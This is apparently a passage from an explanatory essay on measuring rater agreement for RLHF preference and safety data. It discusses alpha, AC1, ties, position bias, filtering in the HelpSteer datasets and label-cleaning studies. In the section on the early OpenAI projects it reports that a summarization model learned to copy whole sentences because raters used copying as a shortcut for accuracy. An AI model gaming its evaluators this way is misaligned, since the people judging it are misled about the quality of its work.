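The new raters matched Anthropic's original label 59% of the time. De Langis and colleagues compare this with the 63% agreement Anthropic reported with its own raters, and consider it reasonable. The two figures correspond to alphas of about 0.18 and 0.26. Many of the pairs were probably hard to choose between because neither reply was very good. In one, the user asks for flavourings for beef patties, and one reply suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The rater whose reading the paper illustrates chose the other reply, which goes off topic and discusses mayonnaise as a weapon.

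The study also tracked how participants moved between the prompt and the replies by blurring all the text except where they held the mouse. Raters who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two replies, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. Hesitation therefore seems to explain some of the disagreement. But the differences are small, and researchers can't use them to tell a rater who wavered from one who firmly preferred the other reply. Reading through a moving window is also an unusual way to judge a chatbot and may have lowered agreement.

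### Which reply comes first

The conversion fails when the preferred reply tends to appear in the same position. Suppose two raters judge ten pairs and agree on nine. If the better reply always comes first, they choose "first" 19 times and "second" once. Two of those 20 choices drawn at random differ 10% of the time, which is also how often the raters disagree, so alpha is 0. If the replies in four of the agreed pairs swap positions, alpha rises to 0.81, even though both raters still prefer the same replies.

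| Arrangement | Both chose first | Both chose second | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply always first | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.00 |
| Four agreed pairs swapped | 5 | 4 | 1 | 90% | 0.81 |

The zero is correct. Because the better reply is always first, the record looks like that of two people who click "first" every time, except for one slip.

Analysts can create this problem by accident when new raters judge pairs from an existing dataset. Recording only whether each rater sided with the original choice has the same effect as always listing the originally chosen reply first. If two new raters each side with the original choice 90% of the time and agree with each other on 86% of pairs, alpha on those records is 0.22, although 2P − 1 is 0.72.

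The best solution is to shuffle the order of the replies separately for each rater and record which reply each rater chose, rather than its position. Separate shuffling keeps raters who click without reading from inflating alpha. Two raters who always click the left-hand reply will agree on every pair if they see the same order, and alpha can be 1 once the analyst converts positions to replies. If each sees a different random order, they agree on about half the pairs and alpha is about 0. De Langis and colleagues randomised positions in every trial and found no sign that their raters favoured either side.

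If the data already exists, an analyst can symmetrise it by treating "first" and "second" as interchangeable. This sets the expected disagreement at one half, so alpha becomes 2P − 1. Symmetrising removes the effect of an arbitrary ordering but can't detect careless clicking. It would also be wrong where the categories have their own meaning, as when every pair compares model X with model Y. If X wins 95% of the time and the raters rarely agree on which prompts Y wins, a low alpha correctly reflects that disagreement.

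### Ties and strength of preference

A tie option changes the agreement expected by chance. Suppose raters choose the first reply 40% of the time, the second 40% and a tie 20%. Two random verdicts then match 36% of the time instead of 50%. Raw agreement of 70% gives a nominal alpha of 0.53, while 2P − 1 would give 0.40. *mimeo* (2026), which showed each pair to AI judges twice with the answers swapped, does not compare their consistency with 50%, because the level expected by chance depends on how often each judge calls a tie.

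Nominal alpha also treats a disagreement between "first" and "tie" as being as large as one between "first" and "second". Coding the verdicts as −1, 0 and 1 and using the interval function corrects this. In the example, where raw agreement is 70%, interval alpha is 0.81 if every disagreement involves a tie and 0.25 if every disagreement is between opposite winners.

Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual raters called ties between 0% and 25.7% of the time, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. The paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, though a rater who readily calls one option better might just be guessing more often. Leaving out the tie option, as the HelpSteer2-Preference project did, simplifies the arithmetic but makes raters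 guess when they think two replies are equal, and two raters' guesses match only half the time.

With labels for strength of preference, interval alpha can give more weight to a disagreement over *how much* better a reply is than to one over *which* reply is better. If that project's six options are numbered from 1 ("Response 1 is much better") to 6 ("Response 2 is much better"), two raters who choose "slightly better" for different replies are one step apart, while two who choose "much better" and "slightly better" for the same reply are two steps apart. Interval alpha squares these distances, so the second disagreement counts four times as much as the first. Numbering the options −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 gives the two disagreements equal weight, which is still hard to defend.

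For a reward model trained only on which response raters preferred, the relevant alpha is the one calculated from that choice alone, ignoring how strong the preference was. Alpha on the full scale is worth adding if the developer also uses preference strength in training.

### Full rankings

When raters rank several replies, researchers often report Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. It adds up the ranks that each reply received and measures how far these totals spread out. If *m* raters rank *k* replies, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances of the totals from their mean, then

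$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(k^3-k)}$$

Suppose Ana ranks four replies A, B, C, D. Ben swaps the last two, and Cara swaps the first two. The rank totals are 4, 5, 10 and 11, so *S* is 37 and *W* is 0.82. *W* is 1 when all the rankings are identical, but random rankings give an average of 1/*m*, or 0.33 with three raters, rather than 0. Converting *W* to the average rank correlation between pairs of raters, (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), corrects for this, because that correlation averages 0 for random rankings. Here it is 0.73.

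The correction matters most when there are few raters. Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, had four people with experience in data science compare AI-written reports in sets of five. W ranged from 0.51 to 0.65. That sounds respectable, but it corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.35 to 0.53. (Researchers can also apply ordinal alpha to ranks, as *Graph2Counsel* (2026) does for experts' rankings of counselling dialogues, with results of about 0.70 on most qualities.)

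If a developer splits these rankings into pairs for training, the three possible pairings of raters agree on 14 of 18 comparisons, or 78%. This makes 2P − 1, which equals the average of Kendall's tau, 0.56. It is lower than the rank correlation of 0.73 because the rank correlation squares distances and so gives little weight to a swap of neighbours. For training on pairs, 0.56 is the better guide, since each swap reverses a label.

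The pairs from one ranking aren't independent observations. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. Four replies make six pairs, which could come out in 64 ways if judged separately, but only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking. One opinion can also affect many pairs. If two raters rank nine replies and differ only over one, which the first puts at the top and the second at the bottom, they disagree on 8 of the 36 pairs.

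Agreement can still be averaged over such pairs, but the pairs aren't independent evidence, so an analyst estimating a confidence interval should resample whole prompts with all their rankings. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) make a related correction in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, where they turn an AI judge's scores for ten documents into 45 pairs. Ten scores contain only nine independent differences, so each pair gets a weight of one fifth, for a total weight of nine.

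None of these measures of agreement on pairs can be used if raters never judge the same pair. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), each of five evaluators compared a separate set of 170 pairs for each claim, which covered more material but ruled out both alpha and kappa. The paper reports that 83–89% of an evaluator's choices fitted the ranking implied by those choices. This is evidence that each evaluator was consistent, but evaluators with incompatible tastes could all score 100%, so the paper also compares their rankings.

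### When almost every reply is safe

Safety labels are often lopsided because most replies are harmless. Suppose two raters label 100 replies. Both call 95 of them safe and 1 unsafe, and they disagree on the other 4. They agree on 96% of replies, but only 6 of their 200 labels are "unsafe", so two labels drawn at random would differ only 5.8% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.040/0.0585, or 0.32. Under Krippendorff's rule, the project should reject these labels despite the 96% agreement.

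Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, because Cohen's kappa behaves in the same way. The best-known remedy is Gwet's AC1, which for two labels is

$$AC_1 = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = 2p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of all labels that are "unsafe". In the example *p* is 0.03, the chance agreement $P_e$ is 0.058, and AC1 is 0.96.

Gwet argues that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that they guess on only some items. Chance agreement should therefore be the probability that at least one rater guesses, multiplied by the probability that a guess produces a match. Gwet sets the second probability at one half, assuming a guess is equally likely to be either label. The first can't be observed, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are divided, using 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly all the labels are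 the same. Multiplying this estimate by one half gives the formula for $P_e$.

With *K* labels, the chance term becomes

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k} p_k(1-p_k)$$

As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, this can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters answer entirely at random.

For two labels, alpha and AC1 both use the quantity 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of ratings that have one of the labels. It is the expected *disagreement* in alpha, apart from a small-sample correction, and the expected *agreement* in AC1. In the example, alpha therefore compares the observed disagreement of 4% with an expected disagreement of 5.8%, while AC1 compares it with 94.2%. When the labels are evenly divided, the expected disagreement is 50% for both, and both coefficients equal 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the observed agreement.

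Alpha and AC1 can even move in opposite directions. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compares the labels that four AI systems gave to company filings under two rules about which documents to count. Switching rules brought the share of positive labels closer to one half. Kappa rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of systems, though the changes were small, at most 0.016.

Gwet supports AC1 with an example in which two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both call 118 positive, and they split on the other 7. They agree on 94.4% of people, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet thinks the raters clearly have high reliability, and AC1 is 0.94. But the raters never called the same person negative. If they were labeling replies and "negative" meant "unsafe", their AC1 would be 0.94 even though they hadn't agreed on a single unsafe reply.

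Krippendorff responds in *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) that data with little variation contains little information about reliability. The paper proposes two measures of that information, similar in spirit to statistical power, to report alongside a reliability coefficient. The 100 replies illustrate the point. Each row of this table differs from the next by one label from one rater.

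| Both unsafe | Split | Both safe | Raw agreement | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 95% | −0.02 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 4 | 95 | 96% | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 3 | 95 | 97% | 0.56 | 0.97 |

Alpha is unstable because it depends almost entirely on a handful of "unsafe" labels, while AC1 is stable because it depends mostly on the 95 replies that no rater labelled unsafe. A project can't learn much from either number here about whether its raters recognise unsafe replies, but alpha's instability is at least a warning that there are too few "unsafe" labels to judge.

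### Good raters and good data

Gwet is mainly concerned with how good the raters are, and Krippendorff with how good the data is. Good raters can still produce poor data when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each label safe and unsafe replies correctly 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of replies, regardless of how many are unsafe. If half the replies are unsafe, alpha and AC1 are both 0.81. If only 1% are unsafe, alpha drops to 0.14 and AC1 rises to 0.89.

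Alpha falls even though the raters are as skilled as before. But they now call about 6% of replies unsafe, and only about one in six of those replies is actually unsafe. A reward model trained on these labels would learn what "unsafe" means mostly from false alarms. For training data, this seems a better reason to trust alpha than Gwet's argument is for trusting AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports a similar objection from Vach and Gerke, who argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than giving a better estimate of the same quantity.

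Gwet's assumption that raters who guess are equally likely to pick either label is also doubtful for safety work. A bored rater who has seen 50 harmless replies in a row will probably just click "safe" on the next one. Two such raters would have high raw agreement and a high AC1.

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, asked two physicians to check patient narratives and questions for a medical benchmark. One approved 98% and the other approved everything, for an AC1 of 0.979. When one of two raters never varies, kappa is exactly 0, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) found in every such case. Neither statistic shows whether the second physician read the items carefully, because approving everything gives no evidence that a rater can tell good items from bad.

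Yan and colleagues call an AC1 above 0.8 "almost perfect", using the verbal scale that Landis and Koch made for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1 because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable.

Likert ratings can be lopsided too. AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by counting near misses as partial agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) uses it for ratings of AI-generated legal summaries, where two raters gave almost everything a 4 or 5. Weighted kappa was unstable on these ratings, and for one quality both raters gave every item a 5, so coefficients based on variance couldn't be calculated. AC2 is still defined in such cases, but we don't know whether the raters would have recognised a summary that deserved a 2.

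The most prominent use of Gwet's coefficients in this field was in *Llama 2* (2023), where Touvron, Martin and colleagues reported rater agreement for Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They chose AC1 and AC2 because they found these measures the most stable across different kinds of measurement. Three raters compared models' replies for helpfulness on a seven-point scale, and AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest when the two models were about equally good and highest when one was clearly better. These figures come from evaluations of finished models, so they don't directly measure the reliability of the data that trained Llama 2's reward models.

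Agreement on safety was much higher, between 0.70 and 0.95, with an average of 0.92 for replies from Llama 2's own chat models. Touvron and colleagues found lower agreement on batches from models that often broke the safety rules, such as Vicuna, and higher agreement where violations were rare. Replies that break the rules may be harder to judge. The way AC1 is calculated could also account for part of the difference, since the raters with 95% accuracy have an AC1 of 0.81 on the mixed batch and 0.89 on the mostly safe one.

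In a more recent human study by Schmidt and colleagues, only 11.8% of answers to the question of whether a search result fully met the user's need were "yes". For this question, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. These figures imply that raw agreement was about 88%, but that when one person said "yes", another agreed only about 48% of the time.

### What to report

Agreement on the rare label is the figure most often missing. In the example of 100 replies, only two of the six "unsafe" labels had a match from the other rater, so agreement on "unsafe" was one third. This figure is always close to alpha when a label is rare, and it is much easier to explain. *Graph2Counsel* dropped alpha for safety because unsafe sessions were so rare, and instead reported the percentage of sessions on which its experts agreed. A percentage near 100 might hide complete disagreement about the few sessions that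 any expert marked unsafe.

For rare safety labels, a project should publish the table of counts, because readers can calculate every other figure from it. Failing that, it should report raw agreement, how common each label was, alpha, and agreement on the rare label. Some researchers add AC1, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes recent language studies that report it alongside kappa when labels are very unbalanced. Including AC1 in this way does no harm, but it shouldn't be reported alone. For pairwise choices, a project should at least report raw agreement, the share of ties, alpha on direction, and whether each rater saw the replies in a separately shuffled order.

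No agreement coefficient can make up for having too few unsafe replies. If 3% of replies are unsafe, a random sample needs nearly 1,700 replies to include about 50 unsafe ones. Selecting replies that are likely to be unsafe and having several raters judge those is much cheaper. The project then has to report that it selected replies this way, because alpha will describe the selected sample and not the ordinary stream of replies. For two raters who are each right 95% of the time and make errors independently, alpha is about 0.81 when half the replies are unsafe and 0.14 when 1% are.

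## The case for treating disagreement as random error

Developers train reward models on much preference data that fails Krippendorff's rule. The working assumption is that one response in each pair is better, each label is a noisy reading of which one it is, and the noise averages out. Developers who hold this view treat disagreement as error, and they reduce its effect by collecting more labels, taking majority votes or discarding suspect labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as the standard way to combine labels from several raters.

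If the errors are random, training averages them out even without a majority vote. If raters pick the better response 83% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward difference is about 1.6. A majority of three such raters is right 92% of the time, which raises the difference to about 2.5. Random errors therefore shrink the gap between rewards but don't change their order, provided that raters are right more often than not and the model is trained on enough similar pairs. For the same reason, Reidsma and Carletta's simulated network tolerated random mistakes.

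### The early OpenAI projects

The numbers usually cited for this view come from two OpenAI projects. In the first, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They first asked raters to score responses from 1 to 10, but found it hard to tell how well a rater was doing. Two good raters would often put responses in roughly the same order but give them different numbers, so the researchers had to rescale the scores before comparing them. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted as the model's output changed. Because of these problems, the researchers switched to having raters pick the best of four responses.

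To measure agreement, they had five raters answer 5% of the questions, and two of the authors labelled a sample of 100 of these.

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and raters, which conflicts with these figures from its appendix.)

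On the random-error view, the authors judged the same underlying quality more carefully. Ziegler and colleagues were less sure. They wrote that averaging more labels "does not resolve all the practical difficulties with ambiguity", because a rater who faces four flawed summaries has to decide whether, for example, an inaccuracy is worse than an omission. They suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary instead. Two raters who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

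Their summarization results also contain an error that voting didn't remove, because a majority vote preserves a shortcut that raters share. Some raters apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and the model trained on 60,000 labels learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. In the final evaluation, majorities of three raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers took this as a sign that the raters weren't judging what they were supposed to.

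In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) responded by working much more closely with their raters. New raters practised on a shared set of comparisons, sometimes with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. Each rater got 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool so that the researchers could keep checking agreement.

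Raters in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. On comparisons with enough shared labels, taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected only one label per comparison, to get as many comparisons as possible.

On a separate set of summaries, raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers matched each other 73% of the time. The raters' figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had trained and selected them to agree with the researchers. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with one another. On the random-error view, discussion corrected their mistakes, but Krippendorff would call the 95% deceptively high.

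### What 72% agreement implies

The simplest random-error model makes a prediction that these figures can test. Suppose every rater has the same chance *q* of picking the better summary in every pair, and that their errors are independent. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.72$$

which gives a *q* of about 0.83. A majority of three is right if at least two of its members are:

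$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) \approx 0.92$$

The researchers make mistakes too. If they are also right 83% of the time, they should match the majority in 78% of cases (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). The observed figure was 77%.

This fit is good for a model with only one adjustable number, but models in which some pairs are harder to judge than others can fit just as well. Each row of the next table is based on a different assumption about how often people choose the better summary, and all three give 72% agreement between two raters.

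| Assumption | Majority of three agrees with a researcher |
|---|---|
| 83% choose the better summary in every pair | 78% |
| 90% do so in half the pairs, and 74.5% in the other half | 77% |
| Everyone does so in 44% of pairs, and the rest are coin flips | 72% |

Voting did help, which is evidence against the third row. A one-point difference is too small to decide between the first two rows, but other evidence favours the second. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Agreement among the researchers themselves also varied with difficulty, from about 65% to 80%, so rater skill doesn't explain all of the variation.

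*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models label accuracy as depending on both the rater's ability and the difference in quality between the responses. In one of its worked cases, where response quality follows a bell curve, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling either the raters' ability or the spread in quality raises this to 77.8%. An agreement rate therefore depends on the responses being compared as well as on the raters.

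Difficulty also affects how much extra labels help. In the second row of the table, a majority of three is right on 97% of the easier pairs and 84% of the harder ones. On a coin-flip pair, adding a second and third rater doesn't improve accuracy. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate how many labels it takes to estimate the share of people who prefer a response to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A pair on which people split evenly needs 97 labels, and a pair on which 90% agree needs 35. Three labels are therefore often enough to identify the more popular response but too few to show whether its lead is narrow or wide.

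More fundamentally, the arithmetic can't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. The number *q* is the share of people who choose the more popular summary. If 17% of people sincerely prefer the other one, two raters still agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three matches another person 78% of the time. Asking the same raters again would help separate the two explanations, because they are unlikely to repeat a random slip but should repeat a choice that reflects a settled taste.

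### How filtering raises reported agreement

Reported agreement is much higher in several widely used datasets than in the early projects, but much of the increase comes from researchers removing data rather than from raters improving.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people score each response on five-point scales. If the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people scored the response. The researchers kept the three scores closest together. Their contractor also removed scores from raters it considered untrustworthy and from raters who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples, whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. The final dataset contains about half of all the annotations.

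The same group filtered its later datasets in similar ways. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest preference labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were more than two steps apart. They then left out the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, as when two raters slightly preferred the first response and a third slightly preferred the second. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,400 raters, including working programmers and people with science degrees. They again kept the three closest labels and dropped pairs with a wide spread.

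| Data | Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores | First collection | 0.465 |
| | After clearer guidelines and removal of raters and outlying scores | 0.706 |
| | After dropping disputed samples | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Raw labels | 0.489 |
| | After keeping the closest three and dropping disputed pairs | 0.843 |
| | After dropping ties | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | After similar filtering | 0.890 |

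Agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference ranges from 0.857 for the multilingual part to 0.897 for the programming part, all measured after filtering. Wang and colleagues attribute this to strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. They may be right, but comparing the filtered 0.890 with the earlier dataset's raw 0.489 would be a poor way to judge how much the raters had improved.

Keeping only the labels closest to each other would raise agreement even if the raters were guessing. Suppose five people each flip a coin to choose between two responses. At least three of them must choose the same response, so keeping the three closest labels always gives perfect agreement.

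The effect is nearly as strong on a five-point scale. If five people score every response at random, with each score equally likely, interval alpha for all their scores is 0. Keeping only the three closest scores for each response raises it to about 0.82. Under the HelpSteer2 rule, which adds two raters only after a wide disagreement, it is about 0.67. The two-point limit wouldn't filter out these random scores either. The median of any five scores on this scale is always within two points of the lowest or the highest, so three of the five always fall within the limit.

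The HelpSteer2 raters were clearly not guessing, since their first kappa was 0.465. Some of the rise to 0.706 reflects real improvements, such as telling raters whether to consider earlier turns of a conversation when judging coherence. But the final figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from better judgments and how much from deleting judgments that differed. It also doesn't predict how often a new rater would agree with the published label. The raw figure is more useful for that, and projects that filter their data should report both.

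Filtering could still help training. A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on about 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench. The same base model scored 66.1% when Wang and colleagues trained it on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one rater per response. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and responses from stronger models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of agreement. Other researchers have tried to isolate that effect more directly.

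### Does higher agreement make better reward models?

The earliest evidence suggested that filtering preference data did not help. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters how confident they were in each choice, and found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping raters who agreed less with others didn't help either.

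Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used pairs from the same dataset, each judged by several raters. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the range of agreement levels was the most accurate on 1,267 other pairs, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

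The models also differed in which aspects of quality they judged well. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' rewards with experts' scores for news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match. The high-agreement model did best on factual consistency, at 0.75 against 0.35 for the model trained on a deliberate spread of agreement levels. The spread model did better on coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and on whether the summary picked out the important content (0.74 against 0.51). Pairs with unanimous votes tend to differ conspicuously in quality, so a model trained only on them may never learn subtler differences. The study covers only summarization, and its random set had nearly the same mix of agreement as the deliberate spread, so the results are stronger evidence for including difficult pairs than for any particular way of selecting pairs.

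Lin and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion with Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. They trained a first reward model on all the pairs, measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and trained new models on only the pairs with the largest gaps. Assistants trained with the new reward models did better in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
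|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The percentages measure how often GPT-4 preferred the assistant's response to the one the original rater had chosen. Keeping 40–60% of the pairs gave the best results, and performance generally fell when the researchers removed more than about half. They suggest that the remaining pairs were so alike that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference.

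This experiment selected pairs by a model's estimate, so it tested agreement among people only indirectly. To check the estimate, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of the pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for more than half and matched the human label for 83%. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it matched the human label less than half the time. Reward models trained on the filtered data were about as accurate on held-out human labels as those trained on the unfiltered data, but the accuracy predicted from their own reward gaps rose, which means they became more confident. The assistants improved by GPT-4's standard, but these results don't show that the reward models became better at predicting people's choices.

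### Wrong labels and bad pairs

Another way to look for errors is to compare the human labels with the preferences of other reward models. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) did this for Anthropic's data, using the votes of eight strong reward models on each pair. For 7% of pairs, none of the eight agreed with the human label, and for another 19%, only one to three did. In one pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original rater chose a reply that advises asking the dog, over one that suggests a bed and some toys.

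The researchers then had three people re-label 160 pairs and explain their choices. Plain mistakes accounted for 64% of the problems among pairs on which the committee unanimously rejected the original label and the new raters did too, but only 2% among pairs on which the new raters disagreed with each other. Most of those disagreements came from different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions that were matters of taste (28%). The sample is small and the researchers did the sorting themselves, but the contrast is large, and plain mistakes seem to explain very little of why careful raters disagree.

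Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the dataset. They reversed the labels that the whole committee rejected, removed harmlessness pairs with little support from the committee, and kept the disagreements that seemed to reflect taste. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged the assistant trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as one trained on the original data 77% of the time. Because that figure includes ties, two equally good assistants would score above 50%. Accuracy in predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but each model's test set was prepared the same way as its training data. Removing or reversing labels that are hard to predict makes a test easier, so the higher score doesn't show that the model learned more.

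Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained assistants with direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and scored the results with a reward model they had not used for cleaning. The most dependable method removed any pair whose label most of six reward models disagreed with. They also tried reversing those labels instead of removing the pairs.

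| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs removed | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback (labels from an AI model) | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple random-error view. If the suspect labels were simply wrong, reversing them would correct them and should work at least as well as discarding the pairs. On three of the four datasets, reversing the labels worked worse than leaving them unchanged. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Relabelling can't correct these pairs because neither response should be preferred.

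The scores may overstate the benefit of cleaning, because a reward model is likely to give higher scores to assistants trained on data that other reward models approved. Even so, several methods scored worse than no cleaning. Yeh and Li varied the share of data removed for two methods and found that removing 20–30% worked best, although their results differed considerably between datasets.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong also depend heavily on the detector. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic tool that flagged as suspicious 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in the first HelpSteer dataset, 39% in Anthropic's data and 48% in SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. The 39% for Anthropic's data can't be the rate at which raters make random mistakes. Two raters who each got 39% of pairs wrong at random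 would agree only 52% of the time, and the reported agreement is about 63%. Pan and colleagues work with single responses, so the tool may well flag a mediocre response that a rater rightly preferred to a worse one.

They mainly argue that errors are more likely on complex or ambiguous prompts, so methods that apply one error rate to the whole dataset will correct easy items too much and hard items too little. They propose a training method that leaves a set share of the data unmatched, choosing the examples whose labels fit least well with those of similar examples. This handles uneven difficulty better than a uniform correction, but it still treats a label that differs from those of similar examples as probably wrong.

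### What could reconcile the results

The experiments on agreement conflict less than they seem to, because a label's value in training depends both on how likely it is to be right and on how much it adds to what the model has already learned. Raters accurately label pairs with a wide gap in quality, but many of those labels only train the model to rank nonsense below a sensible response. Labels for pairs with a narrow gap could add more, but they are often wrong.

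*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) supports this explanation. It used labels from a simulated judge and found that the most useful pairs were those with small predicted gaps, the reverse of what Lin and colleagues found with human labels. The two studies differ in other ways too, but this reversal is what one would expect if close pairs are informative and people label them badly.

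The same trade-off fits the summarization results. The lowest-agreement set contained pairs on which the raters had split almost evenly, so its labels were close to random. The highest-agreement set had good labels but mostly obvious choices, and the mixed set had some of each. Developers also gain more from discarding difficult pairs when labels are noisier, which may explain why discarding close pairs helped with Anthropic's data while discarding low-confidence labels hurt Stiennon and colleagues' results. On the random-error model, Anthropic's 63% agreement means raters are right about 75% of the time, and the 72% agreement in Stiennon and colleagues' data means they are right about 83% of the time.

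If disagreement is random error, a developer with good raters should spend extra labels on moderately hard pairs, where a majority vote can turn a doubtful label into a fairly reliable one. Obvious pairs need only one label, and a pair that still splits evenly after several labels is a poor source of a single "correct" answer. Better data can also make up for having much less of it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people and AI models checked preference data together. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 of the resulting pairs, 1.8% of a pool of 16 million, beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The curation changed more than rater agreement, however, so the result is evidence for careful selection in general.

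How much random error a model can tolerate is still unclear, even in the simpler setting where researchers train models on problems with checkable answers and deliberately corrupt part of the answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no safe level of corruption, with measurable losses at 20–30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports results close to those from clean data at up to 30% in most settings. Its Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science problems, while Qwen on graph problems and Llama got worse at 50%. Tolerance evidently varies with the model and the subject, so a developer can't assume that an error rate found safe in one experiment will be safe in another. Preference data is harder still because nobody has an uncorrupted answer key.

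### Weighting raters by reliability

A refined version of the random-error view allows raters to differ in accuracy. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and the correct labels together, and uses the estimates in training. Methods of this kind typically start with majority votes as provisional answers, score each rater against them, recount the votes with more weight on the higher-scoring raters, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

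If raters' errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *q* is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One 90% rater therefore outvotes two 70% raters, who would win under a plain majority vote.

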